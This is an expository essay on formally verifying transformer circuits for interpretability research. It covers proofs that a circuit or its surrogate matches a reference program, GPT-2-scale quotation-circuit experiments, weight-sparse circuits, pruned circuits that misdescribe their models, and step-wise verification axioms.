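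The counterexample [2, 0, 2] from the surrogate experiment has a quotation mark between two exclamation marks. It does not establish whether the circuit makes the same choice between two commas. Somani checks this kind of invariance for the GPT-2-scale circuit, and it holds on all 1,280 prompts. But the check compares only prompts on the list, so it does not cover a word that appears in none of them.

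## How the checked network relates to the original model

To certify Somani's bracket program, the solver compared it only with the surrogate. Conclusions about the original language model therefore also depend on how well the surrogate matches the circuit and how well the circuit matches the model.

### The chain from model to program

Call the model M, the circuit C, the surrogate S and the program P. Three links connect them:

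| Link | Condition for every x in D | How to check it |
|---|---|---|
| Model and circuit | d(M, x) = d(C, x) | Run both |
| Circuit and surrogate | d(C, x) = d(S, x) | Run both |
| Surrogate and program | d(S, x) = P(x) | Use the solver, or run both |

The definition of the circuit C must also include a rule for ablation, which means replacing a removed part's output with a value that doesn't depend on the input. Zero ablation uses zero, and mean ablation uses the part's average output over some collection of text. The same retained parts can give different answers under these two rules.

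If all three conditions hold for every input in the same D, then d(M, x) = P(x) for every x in D, because equality carries over from one link to the next. If the links agree on only most inputs, the overall agreement can be lower than that of either link. For example, if D has 1,000 inputs, the surrogate might differ from the circuit on 10 of them and the program from the surrogate on 10, so each link has 99 per cent agreement. If the two groups of 10 don't overlap, the program differs from the circuit on 20 inputs, so they agree on 98 per cent. If the groups are identical and the task has only two possible answers, the program and the circuit give the same answer on those 10 inputs too, and so agree on all of D. The two rates alone therefore guarantee only 98 per cent agreement.

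In general, if each of k links fails on a share ε of the inputs, agreement is guaranteed on at least a share 1 − kε of them. *Validating Mechanistic Interpretations* (Palumbo, Mangal and colleagues, 2025) proves a bound of this form for a network divided into successive steps. With an error rate of 1 per cent per step, the bound guarantees nothing after 100 steps.

The links must also cover the same inputs. If the solver proves that the program matches the surrogate on lengths 5 to 10, but the comparison between the surrogate and the circuit covers only lengths 5 to 8, the result extends to the circuit only up to length 8. Disagreement rates measured on different sets of inputs cannot be added. A circuit that matches its model on 99 per cent of ordinary text could disagree with it on every input in D if such inputs make up less than 1 per cent of ordinary text.

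### Why attention resists exact encoding

Researchers accept the extra link because a transformer's attention layers are hard to express in linear arithmetic. For each position i, an attention head computes a query qᵢ, a key kᵢ and a value vᵢ, which are lists of numbers. It then computes

scoreᵢⱼ = qᵢ · kⱼ

outputᵢ = aᵢ₁v₁ + … + aᵢₙvₙ

The weights aᵢⱼ come from the scores through softmax, and they determine how much position i reads from each position j.

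Attention is ordinary arithmetic when the tokens are known. In a disagreement query, the tokens are unknowns. If an attention query is 2x₁ and a key is 3x₂, their score is 6x₁x₂, a product of unknowns, which linear arithmetic does not allow. The output line adds more such products, because it multiplies weights by values and both depend on the tokens.

In the first layer, each query and each key depends on one token and its position. If the vocabulary is small, the encoder can replace their product with a table that has one score for each pair of tokens at each pair of positions. In later layers, a query may depend on the whole sequence, so a table could need a row for every input in D.

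Softmax causes a separate problem because it is not piecewise linear. It raises e to the power of each score and divides by the sum of these powers, and the results are usually not exact fractions. LayerNorm, the usual normalisation step in a transformer, subtracts the mean from a list of numbers and divides by their standard deviation, so it needs a square root and a division by an unknown.

Somani replaces softmax with sparsemax, an existing piecewise-linear alternative. Sparsemax subtracts the same amount from every score and sets negative results to zero, choosing the amount so that the results add to 1. For scores of 1, 0.6 and −1, it subtracts 0.3 and gives weights of 0.7, 0.3 and 0, where softmax would give about 0.55, 0.37 and 0.07. This removes the exponentials, but the products of queries with keys and of weights with values remain. At the width of GPT-2, where each position carries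 768 numbers, Somani found exact encodings of the neural attention intractable. A ReLU surrogate avoids these operations because it only has to reproduce the circuit's answers.

### The weight-sparse source circuits

The surrogates copied circuits derived from *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*. In that work, OpenAI researchers trained GPT-2-style models on Python code and, after every training step, set all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero. The researchers then wrote 20 tasks with two possible next tokens each and searched, for each task, for the smallest set of nodes that kept the average loss at 0.15 under mean ablation.

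A node here is a single neuron, one channel of an attention head, or one place where a layer reads from or writes to the residual stream, the running list of numbers passed from layer to layer. An edge is one nonzero weight between two nodes. At equal performance, circuits in the sparse models were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models.

The circuit that closes strings has 12 nodes and 9 edges. In the first layer, one neuron responds positively to either kind of opening quotation mark, and another responds positively to a double mark and negatively to a single one. An attention head in layer 10 then uses the first neuron's signal as its key and the second's as its value. The last token always produces the same positive query, so the head reads mainly from the opening mark and copies its type to the end of the string.

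The circuit uses 9 of the 41 edges that connect the two neurons and the head's two channels to the rest of the network. The researchers take this as a hopeful sign that someone could trace such circuits without starting from a task.

Meeting the pruning target does not show that the circuit agrees with the model. The target measures loss against the correct answers, so a circuit can score well on inputs where the model is wrong and the two differ. The target also allows the circuit to make errors. When a circuit gives the wrong mark the higher probability, the right mark has a probability of at most one half, so the loss is at least ln 2, or about 0.69. An average loss of 0.15 therefore allows wrong decisions on up to 0.15/0.69, or about 22 per cent, of inputs. The string-closing circuit makes far fewer errors than that, but a proof about the model would require comparing the circuit and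 the model exactly on all of D.

### Encoding the circuit, copying it or changing the model

Somani distinguishes three settings, which differ in what the solver examines:

| Setting | What happens to the model | What the proof is about |
|---|---|---|
| Direct verification | Pruned to a circuit | The circuit's own trained weights |
| Surrogate | Pruned to a circuit, which a small network then copies | The surrogate, or a table of the circuit's answers |
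| Verified distillation | A program takes the place of an attention head | A circuit in the altered model |

Direct verification involves the fewest steps between the original model and the checked network, but it worked only for circuits from the model with about 8,000 parameters. Even these circuits produced large formulas. A quotation circuit with five edges needed about 113,000 constraints per edge when the model used BandNorm, and about 66,000 after Somani removed the normalisation. A circuit whose attention heads he had replaced with programs needed about 31,000.

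The surrogate approach leaves the model unchanged, so it suits a researcher who wants to test an explanation of an existing model. Somani considers it weaker than verified distillation because the proof applies only to the copy.

In verified distillation, a rule written in a domain-specific language chooses which positions an attention head reads from, based on the tokens and their positions. Learned matrices still determine what the head copies and how it writes the result. The rule's choice is fixed for a given prompt, so the head doesn't multiply queries by keys, and its output is a linear function of its input.

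The program inside the head selects positions, while the reference program P specifies the correct final answer. The equivalence check compares the whole circuit, including the head's program, with P.

Installing a program doesn't guarantee that the model uses it. After installing programs in his small model, Somani retrained it to restore its performance, and it learned to produce the right answers another way. He then removed one program at a time and penalised the model for relying on alternatives, but the behaviour moved to a different attention head further on in the model. To make the model use the programs, he had to remove them both individually and together during training, in both the whole model and the circuit, and replace the new head as well.

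### Building the GPT-2-scale circuit

For the larger experiment, Somani trained a model the size of GPT-2 small with sparsemax and LeakyReLU. Its loss on web text was 3.197, compared with 3.134 for a standard model that he trained the same way. He then removed all 25 LayerNorms during 5,000 further training steps, which raised the loss by 0.0087.

The quotation circuit Somani had selected contained two attention heads, 7.11 (layer 7, head 11) and 9.0 (layer 9, head 0). For each, a search found a program that preserved the required decisions on all 1,280 prompts. Somani installed both programs and retrained the whole model, but it still got some prompts wrong in each of two 10,000-step attempts. A later attempt succeeded after he fixed a bug and added training on the full model's answers. However, removing both programs from the retrained model changed none of its decisions.

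He then audited the model to find out whether retraining had created this bypass. The audit and later tests gave these results:

| What Somani removed | Correct decisions out of 1,280 |
|---|---|
| Both heads, before installing any program | 1,256 |
| Both programs, installed but not yet trained | 1,256 |
| The whole selected circuit, before installing any program | 710 |
| Program head 7.11, with only the circuit running | 640 |

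Half of the prompts need a single mark and half a double one, so a model that always gave the same answer would score 640. Removing the whole selected circuit reduced the score nearly to that level, which is good evidence that the circuit contains something the task needs. But the two heads were mostly unnecessary. Without them, the original model still got 98.1 per cent of the prompts right by another route, and retraining only extended that route to the remaining 24 prompts.

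Somani therefore stopped retraining the whole model. He froze every parameter outside the two program heads and recorded hashes of the frozen values to show that they had not changed. In the simplest version, training adjusts one multiplier g for each head, and the head passes on

g × (what the program head reads)

Removing the head sets this product to zero, whatever g is. The model without its program heads is therefore the same before and after training, so training cannot have built a new bypass. Somani also tried two other versions, one with a separate multiplier for each channel and one that trained the heads' full matrices. All three versions were right on all 1,280 prompts, both in the full model and in the circuit alone. He kept the one with trained matrices because it had the lowest perplexity of the three, 25.57. The model's perplexity was 24.67 before he installed the programs.

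Head 9.0 was still redundant, and a new search for the circuit dropped it. The final circuit has three edges:

embedding → MLP 0 → program head 7.11 → logits

MLP 0 is the feed-forward part of the first layer. The verifier proved all four of Somani's properties for this circuit on the 1,280 prompts.

The three edges in this circuit connect whole components, whereas each of the nine edges in the weight-sparse string circuit is a single weight, so having fewer edges does not by itself make this circuit simpler. In a model of this size, MLP 0 has about 4.7 million weights. Both circuits detect the type of mark early and copy it later with one head. Somani notes this resemblance but says he does not claim that the mechanisms are identical.

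### What the GPT-2-scale proof covers

The proof shows that the three-edge circuit, running alone, chooses the right mark on every prompt in D, but not that the full model depends on the circuit. The full model is also right on all 1,280 prompts, but this was measured by running it, not proved. With both program heads removed, the calibrated model still gets 1,256 prompts right, so it needs the programs on only 24.

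Somani states most of these limits explicitly. He does not claim that the original model's attention carries out the program, that the unmodified model contains a three-edge circuit for this task, or that he has verified a bracket circuit at this scale. His frozen-parameter method keeps the other route visible but cannot remove it.

The result is still useful because it shows how to build a verifiable component. After failing to verify a circuit found by pruning, Somani concluded that at this scale one has to build what one wants to verify. He suggests that the method may also work in ordinary models with softmax, because the verifier never has to encode the frozen parts outside the circuit, but he has not tested this.

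### Equal answers from different mechanisms

Even a chain with no errors shows only that the answers match. The quotation network and the toggle program agree on all eight sequences, although the network adds up the marks and the program flips a flag. A surrogate is even weaker evidence of how the circuit works, because it is trained only on the circuit's answers.

Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, give a toy example in which two parts of the same network compute the same function. The operation XOR, written ⊕, returns 1 when exactly one of two bits is 1. The network combines six nodes with XOR, including

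v₁ = x₂, v₂ = x₁, v₄ = x₁ ⊕ x₂

and its output always equals x₂. Keeping only v₁ gives x₂ directly. Keeping only v₂ and v₄ gives x₁ ⊕ (x₁ ⊕ x₂), which is also x₂. The two circuits share no nodes, but both match the network on every input, so no comparison of answers could establish which of them explains it.

### Pruned circuits that misdescribe their model

Experiments on trained models suggest this is a practical problem. The critic who pointed out that pruning can make random vision networks perform well also replicated the weight-sparse method on simple English stories. The replication reproduced most of the original findings, including the smaller circuits, but several of the circuits did not work the way the model did.

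In one task, the model reads a sentence such as "when Leo was at the store, Mia urged" and has to continue with "him" or "her", matching the first name. The critic pruned the model using only sentences in which one name was male and the other female. Two rules give the right answer on all of these:

| Sentence | Match the first name | Choose the opposite of the second name |
|---|---|---|
| Leo …, Mia urged | him | him |
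| Mia …, Leo urged | her | her |
| Leo …, Peter urged | him | her |
| Mia …, Rita urged | her | him |

The full model was right 89 per cent of the time when the names differed in gender and 81 per cent when they matched, so it must mostly have followed the first rule. The critic ran the pruning 100 times from different random starting points, and 77 runs reached the target loss. Many of those produced a circuit that followed only the second rule. If D contained only the sentences used for pruning, a solver could correctly prove that a program for the second rule was equivalent to such a circuit, even though the program would misdescribe the full model.

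The critic also invented a nonsense task in which the model had to write "is" after a sentence about a man and "when" after one about a woman. Pruning found a circuit of about 30 nodes that did this correctly more than 95 per cent of the time. This circuit was harder to find than the one for the ordinary pronoun task, which needed about 10 nodes, but pruning had still produced a behaviour that nobody trained the model to have.

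Other circuits gave sensible answers but computed them differently from the full model. In the full model, one attention head attended strongly to the earlier name to choose a pronoun. In the pruned circuit, the same head attended equally to every position, which worked only because the retained value channels were nearly inactive except at names. Some nodes also changed meaning. One responded positively to male names in the full model and negatively to female names in the circuit.

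These results are strong evidence that a small, readable circuit with a low loss can be misleading, but weaker evidence against the string-closing circuit in particular. The critic mostly used zero ablation, which gave smaller circuits, and later thought mean ablation might have been more faithful. The OpenAI researchers used mean ablation and also showed that removing a circuit's nodes from the full model badly damaged its performance. They tested their descriptions of individual nodes by changing activations by hand.

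### Comparing the steps as well as the answers

One way to get closer to mechanism is to require agreement partway through the calculation. Palumbo and colleagues divide the network and the program into the same number of steps. Because the network's intermediate results are lists of numbers and the program's are symbols, the researcher also supplies two translators for each step, one from numbers to symbols and one back. An explanation then has to satisfy four axioms:

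| Axiom | What has to match |
|---|---|
| Prefix equivalence | The program's state after i steps and the translated state of the network after i steps |
| Component equivalence | The same two states, when the program's step i starts from the network's own translated state |
| Prefix replaceability | The network's final answer, when the program carries out the first i steps and the network finishes |
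| Component replaceability | The network's final answer, when the program carries out only step i |

Each axiom has an error rate ε, the share of inputs on which it fails. Palumbo and colleagues estimate ε from a test sample and report the upper end of a confidence interval. When D is small, a researcher could instead check the axiom on every input and require ε = 0.

They tried this on a two-layer transformer that decides whether a logical formula is satisfiable. Each formula has up to five variables and ten clauses of two parts, such as "p or not q". The model was right on 99.76 per cent of test formulas. In the proposed explanation, the first layer reads the clauses. Then 34 neurons in the second layer test the formula with different choices of true and false for the variables, and the output is "satisfiable" if any of these neurons is active enough.

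Palumbo and colleagues described the neurons in two ways. The simpler description lists the choices of true and false that activate each neuron, while the other uses small decision trees, which can also say that certain choices suppress it. They got these error rates:

| Description of the neurons | Wrong about which neurons are active | Wrong about the final answer |
|---|---|---|
| Simple lists | 30.9% | 0.29% |
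| Decision trees | 18.2% | 1.28% |

The simple lists predict the model's answers better but its internal state worse. A researcher who compared only answers would therefore choose the less accurate account of the mechanism.

Checking each step alone can also miss errors that build up across steps. In a separate test, Palumbo and colleagues gave each clause a 1 per cent chance of being replaced with a random one. With ten clauses, this should spoil about 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or 9.6 per cent, of the parsed formulas, and the measured error rate was close to that. The results of checking each later step alone did not change, but the error rate for the program's final answer rose from 1.28 to 3.15 per cent, so only some of the mistakes changed the answer.

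The axioms depend on keeping the translators simple. Suppose a network stores 1/x and the program stores x. A translator that can compute 1/x will make the two match, but it then does part of the calculation itself. If the translators can use only linear maps, this program fails on any varied set of inputs.

### Proving properties of the circuit search

Hadad and colleagues use verification earlier, while they search for the circuit. Their algorithm starts with the whole network and tries to remove one component at a time. After each removal, it joins a copy of the remaining circuit to the full network, gives both the same input, and uses a verifier to check whether their outputs can differ by more than a set tolerance. It keeps the removal only if the verifier proves they can't.

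The proof covers a continuous region around each chosen input. On handwritten digits, the usual approach of testing sampled inputs took 0.31 seconds and found circuits of about 13 neurons, but only 19 per cent of these stayed within the tolerance throughout the region. The verified search took 612 seconds on average and found circuits of about 16 neurons, all of which stayed within the tolerance throughout the region. Across four image datasets, 9.5 to 46.5 per cent of the circuits found by sampling met the same requirement.

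Another guarantee concerns the choice of ablation. A circuit may work only because the removed parts have been set to zero or to a particular average. Hadad and colleagues instead require the circuit to stay accurate for any values of the removed parts that some input in a region could produce. Between 33 and 63 per cent of the circuits found with zero or mean ablation passed this test. The test could probably show that some of the circuits in the English-language experiments also depend on the ablation chosen, but Hadad and colleagues tested only small vision networks.

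They also show that a circuit may not be minimal even if every one of its nodes is necessary when removed alone. In the XOR example, v₂ and v₃ both equal x₁, so the circuit {v₁, v₂, v₃} correctly gives x₂ ⊕ x₁ ⊕ x₁ = x₂. Removing any one node breaks the circuit, but removing v₂ and v₃ together leaves v₁, which works alone. Somani's edge-necessity test also removes one connection at a time, so, as he acknowledges, it cannot rule out a smaller circuit that can be reached only by removing several connections together.

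Hadad and colleagues prove that their search avoids the problem if adding components to an accurate circuit never makes it inaccurate, and they give conditions that ensure this. There can still be more than one circuit with no unnecessary parts. For example, {v₁} and {v₂, v₄} both work, and neither contains a smaller circuit that works.

One can also prove a claim about an internal step directly. In *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) studied two GPT-2 attention heads that earlier work had identified as attending to previous occurrences of a repeated word. They asked whether small changes to the embeddings could change which position a head attends to most. Softmax gives the largest weight to the position with the highest score, so the proof can compare scores without encoding softmax. They kept the products of queries and keys as quadratic formulas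 and bounded the effect of LayerNorm.

For changes of up to 0.0005, one head passed certification on all 60 sentences with a repeated name, while the other passed on only one. Certification thus revealed a difference between two heads that earlier work had given the same label. But these changes are much smaller than the distance between two tokens, so the result does not extend to any new sentence.

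### What a claim about answers is still worth

Somani presents the surrogate method as a way to make a proposed explanation refutable, which it can do without proving anything about mechanism. If a circuit carries out an algorithm, its answers must match the algorithm's, so one confirmed disagreement is enough to reject the explanation, as happened with his quotation program. If the answers agree on all of D, the explanation remains possible, but so does every other program that gives the same answers there.

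For some purposes, such as finding out whether a component ever chooses the wrong closing mark on a fixed list of prompts, it doesn't matter how the component chooses. The proof also remains valid if several mechanisms contribute to the answer, provided the solver checked the network that is in use.

Knowing the mechanism is important for predicting what happens outside D. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* describes a circuit of 7 nodes and 4 edges that decides whether a Python list should end with one closing bracket or two. The circuit averages a signal from the opening brackets over all the tokens so far and compares the average with a threshold, although it seems to count how deeply the brackets are nested.

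With made-up numbers, suppose each opening bracket contributes 1 and the threshold is 0.15. After ten tokens, a flat list has an average of 1/10 = 0.1 and a nested one 2/10 = 0.2, so the circuit gets both right. After 20 tokens, the nested list's average falls to 2/20 = 0.1, so the circuit closes only one bracket. On a domain of ten-token inputs, a solver would certify both a program that counts opening brackets and one that averages them, but only the averaging program would also fail at 20 tokens.

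The OpenAI researchers predicted from the circuit that long lists would cause the model to make errors. When they tried such lists, both the full sparse model and ordinary dense models of similar ability failed to close the second bracket.
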